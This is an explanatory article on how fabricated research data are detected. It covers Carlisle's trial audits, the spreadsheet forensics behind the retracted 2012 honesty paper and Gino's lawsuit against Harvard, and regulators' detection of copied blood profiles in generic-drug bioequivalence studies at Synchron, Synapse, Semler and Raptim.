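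| Assumed correlation | Groups too alike | Groups too different | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| Expected by chance | 5% | 5% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.4 is enough to remove the whole excess of trials whose groups are too alike, the pattern most associated with invented data. The excess of trials whose groups are too different is harder to explain away. Klang and Olsson conclude that their results indicate problems with randomisation. That conclusion seems too strong for the sample as a whole, since the real correlations are unknown and surely vary from trial to trial.

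Carlisle listed correlation and unintentional error among the possible causes of his 2017 results. He replied to critics that the method is a good first step for identifying trials that need a closer look. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* makes the same point and adds that only an investigation can establish why published figures are wrong.

A forger who knows about the method could also evade it, quite easily according to the 2017 editorial. The editor of *Anaesthesia*, Andrew Klein, replied that plagiarism software is freely available too, and that his journal still received plagiarised papers every week.

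### The audit of 526 submissions

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) assessed all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He obtained raw data for 153 of them, which let him check more than the baseline tables. He classed a trial as having "false data" if he found problems such as copied rows, impossible values, wrong calculations or material duplicated from other papers. He called a trial a "zombie" if the problems were bad enough that he thought a journal would have had to retract it.

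| | Trials | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| With raw data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without raw data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

A typical paper reported averages and standard deviations for about five baseline measurements, while a typical spreadsheet had 89 rows and 49 columns. He coloured the cells by value so that repeats stood out, plotted each column in its original order to find recurring sequences, examined the digits after the decimal point separately, and sorted the rows in different ways. In one spreadsheet with 536 rows, he found copied blocks only after sorting by age, height and weight. By then, he had edited the trial through five revisions and the journal had published it.

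In another trial he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data for them. Three trials from one team shared some participants, with their ages, heights or weights changed.

A few fakes were visible without raw data. One paper reported 32 percentages, and every one came from an even number of patients, such as 26 out of 100 or 66 out of 100. Duplicating the records of 50 patients to make 100 would produce this pattern.

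The baseline test would have missed most of the 73 trials with false data, because 61 of them had a combined p-value above 0.01. A journal that asked for spreadsheets only when the baseline table looked odd would rarely have found the false data.

### What the 44% and 2% mean

The two percentages come from very different sets of trials, so 44% is not an estimate for trials in general. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for raw data only when he was already suspicious. After that, the journal asked routinely, but mainly for trials from the countries that submitted the most: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

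The change of policy does allow a fairer comparison. The following figures, added up from Carlisle's country counts, cover the five countries that submitted the most trials:

| China, South Korea, India, Japan, Egypt | Submitted | Supplied raw data | Found to have false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | 179 | 13 (7%) | 12 (7%) |
| After | 115 | 99 (86%) | 44 (38%) |

The trials in the second period came from the same countries and went to the same journal, and Carlisle judged both sets. The journal no longer used suspicion to decide which authors had to send spreadsheets, yet the share of trials judged to have false data rose more than fivefold. The trials themselves are unlikely to have become so much worse at the same time, so raw data probably reveal many problems that can't be seen in a manuscript.

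It is much less clear how many of those problems were fabrication. "False data" includes honest error, and a file with thousands of cells has more room for mistakes than a table with ten averages. The journal published two of the trials after the authors fixed errors that seemed unintentional and fairly minor. Carlisle also judged the trials alone, knowing who the authors were. He admits that he might have passed some of the trials he called zombies if other people had submitted them, and he wonders whether bias magnified the differences between countries. Ioannidis (2020) points out in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* that the audit did not measure whether a second person would have agreed.

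Ioannidis also thinks the audit missed many bad trials, because Carlisle could catch only crude fakes. This is plausible, since Carlisle sometimes found false data only on his second or third look at a spreadsheet. Ioannidis then applies the audit's rates to every registered trial from seven countries and arrives at almost 90,000 false trials. This total is unreliable. For Iran, for example, he applies a rate of three in four, based on just four submissions, to 27,064 registered trials.

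Bad trials were often published even after a journal had rejected them. At least 24 of the trials with false data later appeared in journals, three of them in *Anaesthesia*. Scientific American describes a Korean team's trial of breathing tubes, which Carlisle had helped another journal to reject. The team then sent it to *Anaesthesia* with different patient data, and Carlisle recognised it. After this second rejection, the team published it in a third journal, which retracted it in 2017.

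### Asking everyone for raw data

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked for features that could identify problematic trials without raw data. They studied 209 of the later submissions from the same audit. Carlisle's assessments put 35 of these in the worst category, and raw data were available for all 35. Other features did little to identify them. Authors had registered 94% of the worst trials in advance, compared with 93% of the rest. All 35 took place at a single hospital or other centre, as did 97% of the others. The standard tool for assessing risk of bias rated 34% of the worst trials as high risk, compared with 44% of those with milder problems. Bramley and colleagues didn't recheck Carlisle's assessments, so they can't tell whether he was too harsh or too lenient.

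Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, tested whether a journal could routinely request raw data. Over nine months from June 2023, *Anaesthesia* asked for the data from almost every trial it sent to referees. Of 68 teams, 59 (87%) supplied them, although data were listed as available in only 14 of the manuscripts. Six teams reported finding errors in their own manuscripts, and another withdrew its paper without sending any data. This suggests that a request improves some papers even if nobody opens the file. Because the journal asked almost everyone, Bramley could have used the data to estimate how common false data are without Carlisle's selection problem, but didn't examine them for that.

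The work is manageable for a single journal. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on each trial that came with a spreadsheet, though one took him more than 24.

### Integrity checklists

People who write systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier trials, face the same problem after those trials are published. Cochrane, an organisation that produces such reviews, pointed out in *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021) that the usual tools for rating bias assume the data are real. It called for a validated way to identify problematic studies. One existing option was a checklist called REAPPRAISED.

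INSPECT-SR is a newer tool for systematic reviews. Its developers collected possible checks from REAPPRAISED, from a survey of other tools, and from interviews with experts, and left out checks for ordinary bias. Reviewers use it to consider matters such as retraction notices, ethics approval, registration, and whether the results are plausible, then judge whether to trust the trial.

Such checklists prompt reviewers to check things they might otherwise skip, but they rely mostly on published information. Of the 209 manuscripts that Bramley and colleagues examined, only six said the raw data were openly available and 28 offered them on request. Data sharing may be a useful clue. Among 265 trials of inducing labour, those that shared raw data were more likely to meet criteria for trustworthiness, according to AusDoc's *Why don’t studies publish the raw data for experts to scrutinise?*. This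 may be because careful researchers are more willing to share, so a refusal is a reason to ask more questions but only weak evidence of fabrication.

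## Spreadsheet forensics in a 2012 paper on honesty

When researchers post a spreadsheet, they often also reveal its fonts, the names of the people who created and last saved it, and the order in which the program calculates its formulas. These details became evidence against a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. They reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom.

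In 2020 the five authors and two colleagues published six further studies that found no such effect, and posted the data from the 2012 paper. A team of anonymous researchers downloaded the data and published their findings in 2021 on Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons.

### Invented mileages

In one of the 2012 experiments, an American insurer, The Hartford, asked customers to report the odometer readings of up to four cars. Some customers signed at the top of the form and others at the bottom. For each of 13,488 policies, the file contains an earlier reading and the new one, and the difference is the miles driven. Customers who signed at the top reported driving 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom. This looked like honesty, because drivers have a reason to understate their mileage to an insurer.

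The 2020 paper had reported that the two groups' earlier readings differed by about 15,000 miles, long before anyone assigned the customers to a group. It suggested that the randomisation might have failed, as it did in PREDIMED, but the file had much worse problems.

Most people drive a moderate amount, so a chart of honest mileages has a hump, with fewer people who drive very little or a great deal. British government figures based on pairs of odometer readings have this shape. In the insurance data, the time between readings varied by an unknown amount, which would blur the hump. But there was no hump at all:

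| Miles driven by the first car | Policies | Expected if every mileage up to 50,000 were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 115 | 135 |
| 5,000 to 5,500 | 136 | 135 |
| 10,000 to 10,500 | 134 | 135 |
| 49,500 to 50,000 | 126 | 135 |
| Over 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

With more than 13,000 readings, a statistical test should detect even a modest hump in the distribution, but it couldn't distinguish these mileages from numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 50,000 (p = 0.84). The test gave the same result for the other three cars.

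Data Colada concluded that someone had probably added a random number between 0 and 50,000 to each earlier reading, which takes one short formula in Excel. The insurer might instead have excluded cars with high mileages, but the paper mentioned no such exclusion, and it wouldn't explain why the rest of the chart is flat. The rule would also have been strange, since it would drop someone who drove 50,001 miles in three years and keep someone who drove 49,998 in one.

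The final digits supported this because they were suspiciously evenly distributed, unlike those in the diet trial, which were suspiciously uneven. People who write down a mileage by hand often round it, and many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000. Among the new readings these endings were no more common than any others, so a customer was as likely to write 17,498 as 17,500. It is hard to believe that nobody among thousands of customers rounded, though some surely copied the exact figure from the dashboard. Adding a random number to a rounded one would remove the rounding.

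The earlier readings for the first car were in two fonts, 6,744 in Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. Pasting from another file can mix fonts, but these rows also came in pairs. Each of the 22 Calibri policies with four cars had a Cambria match whose earlier readings were higher for all four cars, always by less than 1,000 miles. The 12 Calibri policies with a first car above 350,000 miles had such matches too. Data Colada ran a million simulations designed to make the two halves as alike as possible, and none produced halves as similar as those in the real file. Round numbers were also common among the Calibri readings but not the Cambria ones. Someone had apparently duplicated half the dataset and added random numbers of up to 1,000 to disguise the copies.

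### Who invented them

It is very hard to find an innocent explanation for all of this, but the spreadsheet doesn't show who was responsible. Its properties list Ariely as its creator and Mazar as the last person to modify it. Mazar gave the bloggers an earlier version that Ariely had emailed to her in February 2011. That version already had the two fonts and the same mileages, and Ariely's was the only name in its properties. Its effect was the reverse of what the paper predicted. Ariely told Mazar that he had accidentally switched the group labels, so she switched them back.

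The mileages were therefore already fake when Mazar received them. But the creator's name in a file's properties doesn't show where the numbers came from. Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer. Carrier Management (2021) quotes him as saying that the company collected, entered, merged and anonymised the data before sending them to him.

The Hartford disputed this in 2023, telling Fountain (2023, *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?*) that it had sent Ariely data on only about 3,700 policies and that someone had then manipulated it and added fabricated data. If that is right, duplication explains only part of the increase, because even the Calibri half has 6,744 policies. Ariely replied that his only involvement with the data was getting the file.

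Ariely's employer, Duke University, investigated for almost three years. In *About the investigation of my work*, a statement that Duke approved, Ariely (2024) wrote that the committee found no evidence that he had falsified data or knowingly used falsified data. It did decide that he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the paper, which the authors had already retracted.

### Rows that moved

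Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing the data for another of the paper's experiments, at the University of North Carolina in 2010. The 101 participants received a dollar for each maths puzzle they said they had solved, then filled in a form claiming their travel costs. Some signed the form at the top, some signed at the bottom, and a control group did not sign. Among those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their puzzle scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. Travel claims averaged $9.62 for those who signed at the bottom and $5.27 for those who signed at the top.

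The bloggers, who sign joint posts with their first names, challenged this experiment in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023). The rows in the posted file were in order of group and then ID number, with a few exceptions. They flagged eight rows in the two signing groups. Two had the same ID, 49, and identical personal details. The other six were together at the boundary between the groups, apparently out of sequence. The travel claims in all eight rows were among the most extreme in their groups, in the direction the paper predicted.

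An Excel file can preserve traces of a row's earlier position, even though Excel doesn't keep an audit trail like those in drug laboratories. The file is a bundle of smaller files, one of which, calcChain.xml, lists the cells that contain formulas in the order Excel calculates them. Suppose a user enters formulas in rows 2 to 6, one after another, and then drags row 4 down to row 9. Excel updates the row's address but keeps its place in the list, so the order becomes 2, 3, 9, 5, 6. A checker can infer that row 9 used to be between rows 3 and 5.

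Here is what the bloggers found for five of the six rows at the boundary:

| Participant ID | Group in the posted file | Neighbours in the calculation order | Neighbours' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Signed at the bottom | 3 and 10 | Control |
| 12 | Signed at the top | 8 and 13 | Signed at the bottom |
| 51 and 52 | One in each signing group | 50 and 53 | Control |
| 91 | Signed at the bottom | 90 and 92 | Signed at the bottom |

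The sixth, ID 101, was harder to trace but seemed to have come from the control group. ID 91 was moved within one group, so its move did not affect the result.

Moving the other rows back would remove high travel claims from the sign-at-the-bottom group and low ones from the sign-at-the-top group, which would shrink the reported effect. The bloggers' post reports the huge difference among the eight flagged rows but doesn't give a recalculated result for the whole experiment.

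In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino deleted the eight rows instead. The effect on travel claims was then no longer significant, but the effects on both measures of cheating on the puzzles still were. She also argued that the bloggers had chosen the wrong rows, because IDs 7 and 101 were in sequence and the bloggers had left out other oddities, including a second duplicated ID, number 13. When she deleted the ten rows she thought met their rule, all three effects remained significant. She asked why she would have manipulated data without changing the result.

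But deleting altered rows doesn't restore the original data. In a later post, the bloggers give the example of someone who changes every six rolled on a die to a one. A fair die averages 3.5, and this change lowers the average to about 2.7. Deleting the changed rolls raises it only to 3, because the sixes are still missing.

Gino also objected to the use of the calculation order. She showed that sorting a sheet or filling a column can scramble it, that Excel sometimes rearranges it to save time, and that copying and pasting a row leaves no trace. She found at least one formula out of order in 67 of the 101 rows. Her explanation was that assistants had stacked the paper forms by group and typed them in, with a few out of place.

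She is right that an out-of-order formula is not by itself a sign of tampering, and the bloggers admit they can't explain every odd pattern in the list. But their argument depends on where the out-of-order formulas appear. Accidental scrambling would have to put ID 7 between 3 and 10 by chance, ID 12 between 8 and 13, and so on. Misplaced paper forms would explain why the IDs were out of sequence in the spreadsheet, but not why they were in sequence in the calculation order.

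### An earlier copy of the data

Harvard, where Gino had become a professor, could check the data better. It hired a forensic firm to compare the published data with a file from a research assistant who had helped with the study. (Investigators had already compared two copies of a Moscow anti-doping laboratory's database in a similar way.) *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) describes the firm's findings, which became public through Gino's lawsuit.

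The firm matched 90 of the 101 rows by ID and group. The bloggers had flagged eight IDs, including one in the control group, and all eight were among the 11 rows that didn't match. Someone choosing eight IDs at random would get this result about once in a billion attempts. Six IDs were in both files but under different groups. The assistant's file also had two rows for ID 13 but only one for ID 49, which supports the bloggers' decision to treat the duplicate of 13 as a probable clerical error and the duplicate of 49 as suspicious.

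The changes went well beyond the flagged rows. The firm found entries "modified without apparent cause" in 52% of the responses. Compared with the assistant's file, many values were higher for people who signed at the bottom and lower for those who signed at the top. The effects were weaker in the assistant's file.

This is strong evidence that someone altered the data after the assistant sent them. It doesn't show who did it, although few people handled the file. There is more direct evidence of who changed the data in a 2014 paper that Gino co-wrote. Harvard's investigators found an earlier spreadsheet with certain cells highlighted in grey, and the zeros in those cells had become ones in the published version. The properties of both files listed Gino as having created and last saved them. *Data Falsificada #5* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2026) returns to this evidence but attributes the changes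 only to "someone using her computer", which is about as much as file properties can establish. Gino denies falsifying any data.

### Harvard's findings and the lawsuit

The bloggers had reported four of Gino's papers to Harvard Business School in 2021. Its investigation concluded in a 1,288-page report that she had committed research misconduct. Harvard asked the journals for retractions, put her on unpaid leave in 2023, and revoked her tenure in May 2025. Harvard had not revoked any professor's tenure since it formalised its tenure rules eight decades earlier, according to Ethier (2026) in *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*. Gino sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million in August 2023. A federal judge, Myong Joun, dismissed the claims against the bloggers in 2024.

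File metadata then became evidence in a second dispute. In October 2023 Gino announced that she had found the correct dataset for one of the disputed studies, and that it fully matched the published results. Harvard says she fabricated it. Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, describes the analysis by Harvard's expert, Julian Ackert. (Simonsohn is one of the bloggers she sued.)

Harvard had copies of Gino's work laptop from 2021 and 2024. Ackert found the file only in the later copy. The earlier copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but its contents were different. Excel recorded the later file's last save as 23 September 2023, while the Mac's file system recorded it as 17 July 2010. Saving a spreadsheet updates both dates, and copying it updates only the Mac's, so the Mac's date can be later than Excel's but should not be earlier. Ackert concluded that someone had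 backdated the file by hand.

According to the laptop's log, someone plugged in a USB drive at about 5:32 pm on 23 September 2023 and copied the file from it 18 seconds later. The username on the file differed from the laptop's, and Ackert believes that username belonged to a personal computer Gino bought that year. Harvard countersued for defamation over the file in August 2025. Gino denies the accusation, and the court has not ruled on whether the file is genuine.

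On 2 November 2026 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims, averting a trial due in December. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Joun found Harvard's decision to sanction her had a substantial basis in the evidence at the time, but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct.

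Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider her claim for breach of contract, as Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. She argues that he applied the wrong standard and that only one of the four papers, from 2020, fell within Harvard's six-year limit for allegations. She also says that Harvard's finding on that paper relied on a computer file timeline that forensic experts on both sides disagreed with. Harvard's counterclaim is still pending, along with its request for sanctions over evidence it says she destroyed.

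## Matching blood profiles in generic drug studies

In the honesty paper's insurance file, someone had apparently copied half the customers' records and added small random numbers to hide the copying. Drug regulators have found a similar pattern in studies of generic medicines, where pairs of volunteers had almost the same amount of drug in their blood at nearly every time point. In these studies, the small differences probably came from measuring the same blood twice and recording the results under two names.

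Drug makers often pay a contract research organisation to run these studies. A failed study can keep the client's product off the market, so the organisation has a reason to produce a passing result. But the regulator can check each volunteer's measurements as well as the averages, so it can look for copied profiles.

### How a bioequivalence study works

The maker of a generic drug has to show that its product is **bioequivalent** to the original, meaning that the body absorbs the active ingredient at a similar rate and to a similar extent (FDA, *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*, 2024). It doesn't have to repeat the trials that showed the original drug works.

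In the usual crossover design, each volunteer takes both the generic (the "test" product) and the original (the "reference") in random order, with enough time between them for the first dose to leave the body. Staff take blood before each dose and many times afterwards. *Population pharmacokinetic analysis of rivaroxaban in healthy volunteers and patients* describes a trial in which 36 volunteers took four doses of a blood thinner, each a week apart. They gave 18 blood samples for each dose, the last after 48 hours.

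A concentration-time profile charts the drug's concentration in one volunteer's blood after one dose. Its two summary numbers are **Cmax**, the highest concentration, and **AUC** (the area under the curve), which measures total exposure to the drug over time.

For each of these, the statistician calculates the ratio of the test product to the reference and averages it across volunteers as a geometric mean, so that a ratio of 2 in one volunteer and 0.5 in another average out at 1. The test product passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the average ratio lies entirely between 0.80 and 1.25. These limits are symmetrical for a ratio, because 0.80 is 1/1.25. A drug with an average ratio of 1 can still fail if the volunteers' ratios vary so much that the interval extends past a limit.

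### How to rescue a failing drug

Suppose a generic drug produces peak blood levels 35% higher than the original does, so its true Cmax ratio is 1.35 and an honest study would almost certainly fail. Someone at the laboratory secretly calculates the ratio when half the results are in, sees the problem, and swaps the test and reference labels on the remaining volunteers' samples. The ratio for that half becomes 1/1.35, or 0.74. The geometric mean of the two halves is √(1.35 × 0.74), or 1.00.

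The swap also makes the ratios vary more between volunteers. This widens the confidence interval, so the swap works best in a large study.

*Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (Fuglsang, 2021) describes a version that regulators have documented. After the secret look, the laboratory reanalyses blood from earlier volunteers under the names of later ones, with the generic and the original switched or with some samples diluted. Reusing blood with known results gives the forger more control than swapping the later volunteers' own samples. The crossover design makes the switch easy. If volunteer 5 took the generic first and volunteer 50 took the original first, running volunteer 5's tubes in order under volunteer 50's name records each product's results as the other's.

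This leaves two traces. The ratio changes direction partway through the study, and some early volunteers have near-twins among the later ones.

Other methods leave neither trace. *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence* (Schütz, 2024) mentions organisations that gave volunteers only the reference product, so the study compared the original drug with itself.

### Synchron's two groups

FDA inspected Synchron Research Services in Ahmedabad, India, in November 2019. In one study of 72 people, the test product seemed to give higher peaks than the reference in the first half of the subjects and lower peaks in the second half. The inspectors asked Synchron to analyse the two parts separately. FDA set out the results in a letter to the firm in 2021:

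| Subjects | Measure | Test/reference ratio | 90% confidence interval | Bioequivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | Cmax | 1.36 | 1.16 to 1.59 | No |
| 1 to 41 | AUC | 1.23 | 1.10 to 1.37 | No |
| 42 to 72 | Cmax | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.89 | No |
| 42 to 72 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.89 | No |
| All 72 | Cmax | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.19 | Yes |
| All 72 | AUC | 0.99 | 0.89 to 1.10 | Yes |

These two groups failed in opposite directions, and neither group's intervals include 1. Part of a study can easily fail on its own because fewer subjects mean a wider interval, but that would not readily explain this pattern. The second group's Cmax ratio is also almost exactly the 0.74 (1/1.36) that a swap would produce. The match is looser for AUC, where a swap would give 0.81 and the observed ratio is 0.75.

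A rough calculation from the two Cmax intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap this wide in about one in 10,000 studies with genuine data. That assumes someone chose where to split the subjects before seeing the data. If the inspectors placed the split where the pattern seemed to change, the evidence is somewhat weaker.

The inspectors then compared the subjects' full profiles and found 16 pairs of nearly identical profiles. Each pair had one subject from the first group and one from the second. In some pairs the two subjects had taken the products in the same order, and in others in opposite orders.

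These pairs cover only 16 of the 31 people in the second group. If the other 15 had a genuine average ratio of 1.36, the 16 would need to average about 0.41 to bring the group down to 0.74. This is possible if the forger chose to copy early subjects with unusually high ratios, or also diluted samples, but the letter doesn't explain it.

The inspectors also found a notebook page that listed 28 subject numbers in 14 pairs. All 14 were among the 16 pairs with matching profiles. There are about 87 billion ways to pair 14 people in one group with 14 in another, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The page had no date or study number, but someone had written "B.F." after the last pair. Synchron said this probably meant "batch failure", and the only batch failure reported in the study was in the run that included those two subjects' samples.

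### Synchron's defence

Synchron agreed that the groups' results diverged but said its investigation had found no errors. It suggested that levels of this drug vary a lot within the same person. FDA answered that such variation should appear throughout the study, not split it in the middle. The variation should also make two people less likely to have matching profiles. Like Smeesters' explanation that he had miscoded his quiz, Synchron's would move the data away from the pattern it was meant to explain.

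The firm also found no statistically significant "cohort effect" and noted that the highest and lowest values of Cmax and AUC were similar in the two groups. FDA replied that the range of values doesn't show the average ratio. A cohort effect normally means a difference in overall blood levels, and swapping test and reference wouldn't change those either.

Synchron listed the numerical differences in concentration for 14 of the pairs to show that the matching profiles were really different. FDA looked at percentage differences instead, which Synchron itself used when it measured some samples a second time to check that its method gave repeatable results. Laboratories generally accept a difference of up to 20% in this check. In each of the 16 pairs, most of the readings were close enough to pass Synchron's check as two measurements of the same sample.

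Synchron then cited four more of its own studies with diverging groups as evidence that this can happen with healthy volunteers. FDA already suspected all four. It had also found no such pattern in comparable studies from other firms, which suggested that the cause was at Synchron and not in the drugs.

Synchron said that the freezer custodian had used the notebook to track pre-dose samples that needed repeat analysis. The firm's records contradicted this. Pre-dose samples from 66 subjects needed repeats, but the page listed only 28 subjects, and the custodian had never taken the pre-dose samples for 13 of those 28 out of the freezer. The explanation also did not account for the numbers being listed in pairs.

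FDA accepted that Synchron's study records were complete. But a complete record of an analysis doesn't establish whose blood was in the tubes.

The agency had raised similar concerns about six other Synchron studies, and decided to reject all data from studies conducted at the firm. It saw no reason to trust the rest of the data from an organisation responsible for false data in these studies. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* reports that between 100 and 200 generic drug applications lost their rating as substitutes for the original drug after the FDA rejected data from Synchron and a second organisation. In Europe, regulators recommended suspending around 100 generics, according to Citeline's *EMA Recommends Dozens Of Suspensions Over Flawed Synchron Studies*.

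### Synapse Labs

The case against Synapse Labs, in Pune, India, began in July 2023, when the European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened a review after a critical inspection. The review covered over 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for European companies, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. That December the agency's medicines committee recommended suspending many of them, and it confirmed this in March 2024 after some companies asked it to reconsider. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024) says national authorities could delay a suspension by up to two years if a medicine was critically important, for example because patients had no alternative.

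FDA found problems in five studies Synapse had conducted for American applications, and in June 2024 it announced that it would reject all of the firm's data. In one study, the test/reference ratios varied as expected in the first half of the subjects but stayed around 1 in the second half. This differs from Synchron's pattern because the ratios in the suspicious half were too consistently close to 1, not reversed.

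Another study tested an iron product in four groups of volunteers, dosed a few days apart. FDA gave these ratios for the AUC of total iron in the blood:

| Group | Test/reference ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

The first three groups together had a ratio of 1.25, with a confidence interval that went up to 1.34, so the study passed only because of the fourth group. Synapse had argued that the results should be similar in every group if nobody had interfered with the analysis. FDA agreed, but pointed out that the results weren't similar.

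This study also had pairs of subjects with matching profiles. Synapse replied that their concentrations differed by as much as 600%, but it had calculated this after subtracting each person's natural iron level. This subtraction can make a small difference look large. Suppose two people both have a natural level of 99, and their readings after a dose are 100 and 106. The readings differ by 6%, but after subtraction the values are 1 and 7, which differ by 600%. When FDA used the original readings, Synapse's 600% difference fell to 18%, and a 400% difference fell to 0.4%.

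Synapse, which had built its own software to detect overlapping profiles, confirmed three of the four pairs that FDA had given as examples in another of the five studies. The firm disputed the fourth because the first measurable concentration differed by 74% and the last by 183%. But the last readings, 2.12 and 48.459 ng/ml, were both below 50.55 ng/ml, the lowest level the method could measure reliably. Of the 15 time points with reliable readings, 13 agreed within 20%. Either side can easily reach the answer it wants by choosing which points to compare, so a fair comparison has to use the whole profile.

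In the same study, the laboratory remeasured some samples as a routine check and got very different results. It blamed a processing error in the first measurements and replaced them with the new ones. The study would have failed with the original values and passed with the replacements.

A processing error would have been strangely selective here, though it is reasonable to suspect one. It would have affected samples around the peak, which determine Cmax, but none of the later samples from the same people, and one subject's samples but not those of another subject in the same run. Synapse only measured the samples a third time to confirm the second result. FDA expected the company to find out what had gone wrong before replacing valid data.

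Synapse also recalculated several results without the suspicious subjects. The studies still passed in some of these analyses, so the firm argued that it had no need to manipulate data. But as with the rows Gino deleted, removing a false profile doesn't recover that volunteer's real one. FDA did not accept the recalculations as a rebuttal.

The agency had no notebook in this case, as far as its letter shows. It relied on the patterns, the replaced results and the lack of a credible explanation, and wrote that it couldn't rule out falsification with certainty. A misconduct finding against a person would have to meet a much higher standard. The lower standard is defensible for drug approval because the company is responsible for showing that its drug is bioequivalent, and it can repeat the study elsewhere.

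In both the Synapse case and an earlier one at Semler Research, FDA said it had found no safety problems linked to the affected drugs. Bad data leave the regulator without evidence that a generic matches the original, but they don't prove that the drug is bad.

### Semler, Raptim and measuring the samples again

In 2015, FDA inspectors found a spreadsheet recording the swaps on a server at Semler Research, in Bangalore. It matched each of subjects 41 to 60 with an earlier subject, such as 41 with 10 and 42 with 16. When the inspectors asked Semler to plot the profiles of these pairs, the paired curves were almost identical. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2016) told drug makers to repeat the studies at another organisation.

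Semler admitted that the spreadsheet documented substitution but said it couldn't determine who had created it. Its outside consultants found no direct evidence of switching, but they couldn't find a physiological explanation for the patterns. The firm also argued that swapped samples would have failed its routine repeat measurements. FDA rejected this argument. Remeasuring a tube that holds the wrong person's blood gives the same wrong result. For the same reason, Synchron's reanalysis of samples for the World Health Organization did little to help its case.

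Repeat measurements are more useful if someone tampered with the analysis but left the stored samples alone. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* (2025) describes a study of the blood thinner rivaroxaban. FDA suspected that someone had manipulated samples from the later volunteers, so it collected 2,392 plasma samples from the site, developed its own method and measured them again. The comparison suggested that the laboratory had changed the volume of plasma it analysed. If an analyst uses half the proper volume but calculates the result for the full volume, the concentration comes out at half its true value. Doing this to samples of the test product taken near the peak would lower the Cmax ratio, which seems to have been the aim.

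FDA (2025) found similar matches at Raptim Research, in Navi Mumbai, in tests that used donated human skin instead of volunteers' blood. The firm measured how much drug from skin products passed through the skin. It divided each donor's skin into 20 pieces, ten for each product. In one study, pieces from several donors had profiles nearly identical to those of pieces from different donors in another study, which Raptim had conducted for a different client. The readings almost always agreed within 20%, and many agreed within 10%.

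Raptim said well-controlled conditions could produce such similar results. But pieces of skin from the same donor gave quite varied profiles, so it is hard to see how controlled conditions could make profiles from different donors, in different studies, match so closely. The firm's outside auditor had found no records of reused samples. FDA replied that it wouldn't expect anyone to record the steps they took to falsify data.

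A client that looked only at its own study would have seen nothing odd, because the matching profile was in another company's file, but FDA could compare the two. FDA rejected all of Raptim's laboratory studies of this kind. It dealt separately with the firm's studies in volunteers, where it suspected "testing into compliance", or repeating a test until it gives the desired result.

### Software that looks for copies and reversals

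Regulators now use software to search for these patterns. Fuglsang's 2021 paper describes two sets of programs, Buster and SaToWIB, that regulators had already used extensively.

Buster charts how a study's results develop, for example by recalculating the ratio and its confidence interval as each subject is added. In a study without manipulation, the ratio fluctuates at first and then settles. In a study like Synchron's, it would settle well above 1 and then drift steadily back towards 1 once the swapping began. Buster can also count runs, which are unbroken stretches of subjects above or below the average. A reversal halfway through produces fewer and longer runs than chance would, although Schütz notes that a test based on runs often misses manipulation.

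SaToWIB compares every profile with every other and ranks the pairs by similarity. The FDA has its own tool, DABERS (Data Anomalies in BioEquivalence R Shiny).

The software only starts an investigation. Ren (2026), in *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications*, explains that FDA reviewers also compare a suspicious study with other laboratories' studies of the same drug, ask the applicant for an explanation, and can request an inspection. In one case, the average Cmax in the first group was 1,342 ng/ml for the test product and 416 ng/ml for the reference. In the second group, the averages were 465 and 1,094, as though the two products had been switched. Inspectors later found a notebook at this site too, listing pairs of subjects with matching profiles. The reviewers also noticed that some products had failed in larger studies elsewhere but passed in smaller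 ones at this site.

### How similar is too similar?

None of these tools has an agreed threshold for calling two profiles copies, partly because each study involves so many comparisons. A study with 72 people and two profiles each has 144 profiles, which make more than 10,000 pairs. Even in an honest study, the closest pair may be very similar. Scheibner, an FDA inspector who worked on the Synchron and Raptim cases, says in the training presentation *Analytical Data Integrity* that one matching pair could be a coincidence, but treats 18 as a reason to look for documents that explain them.

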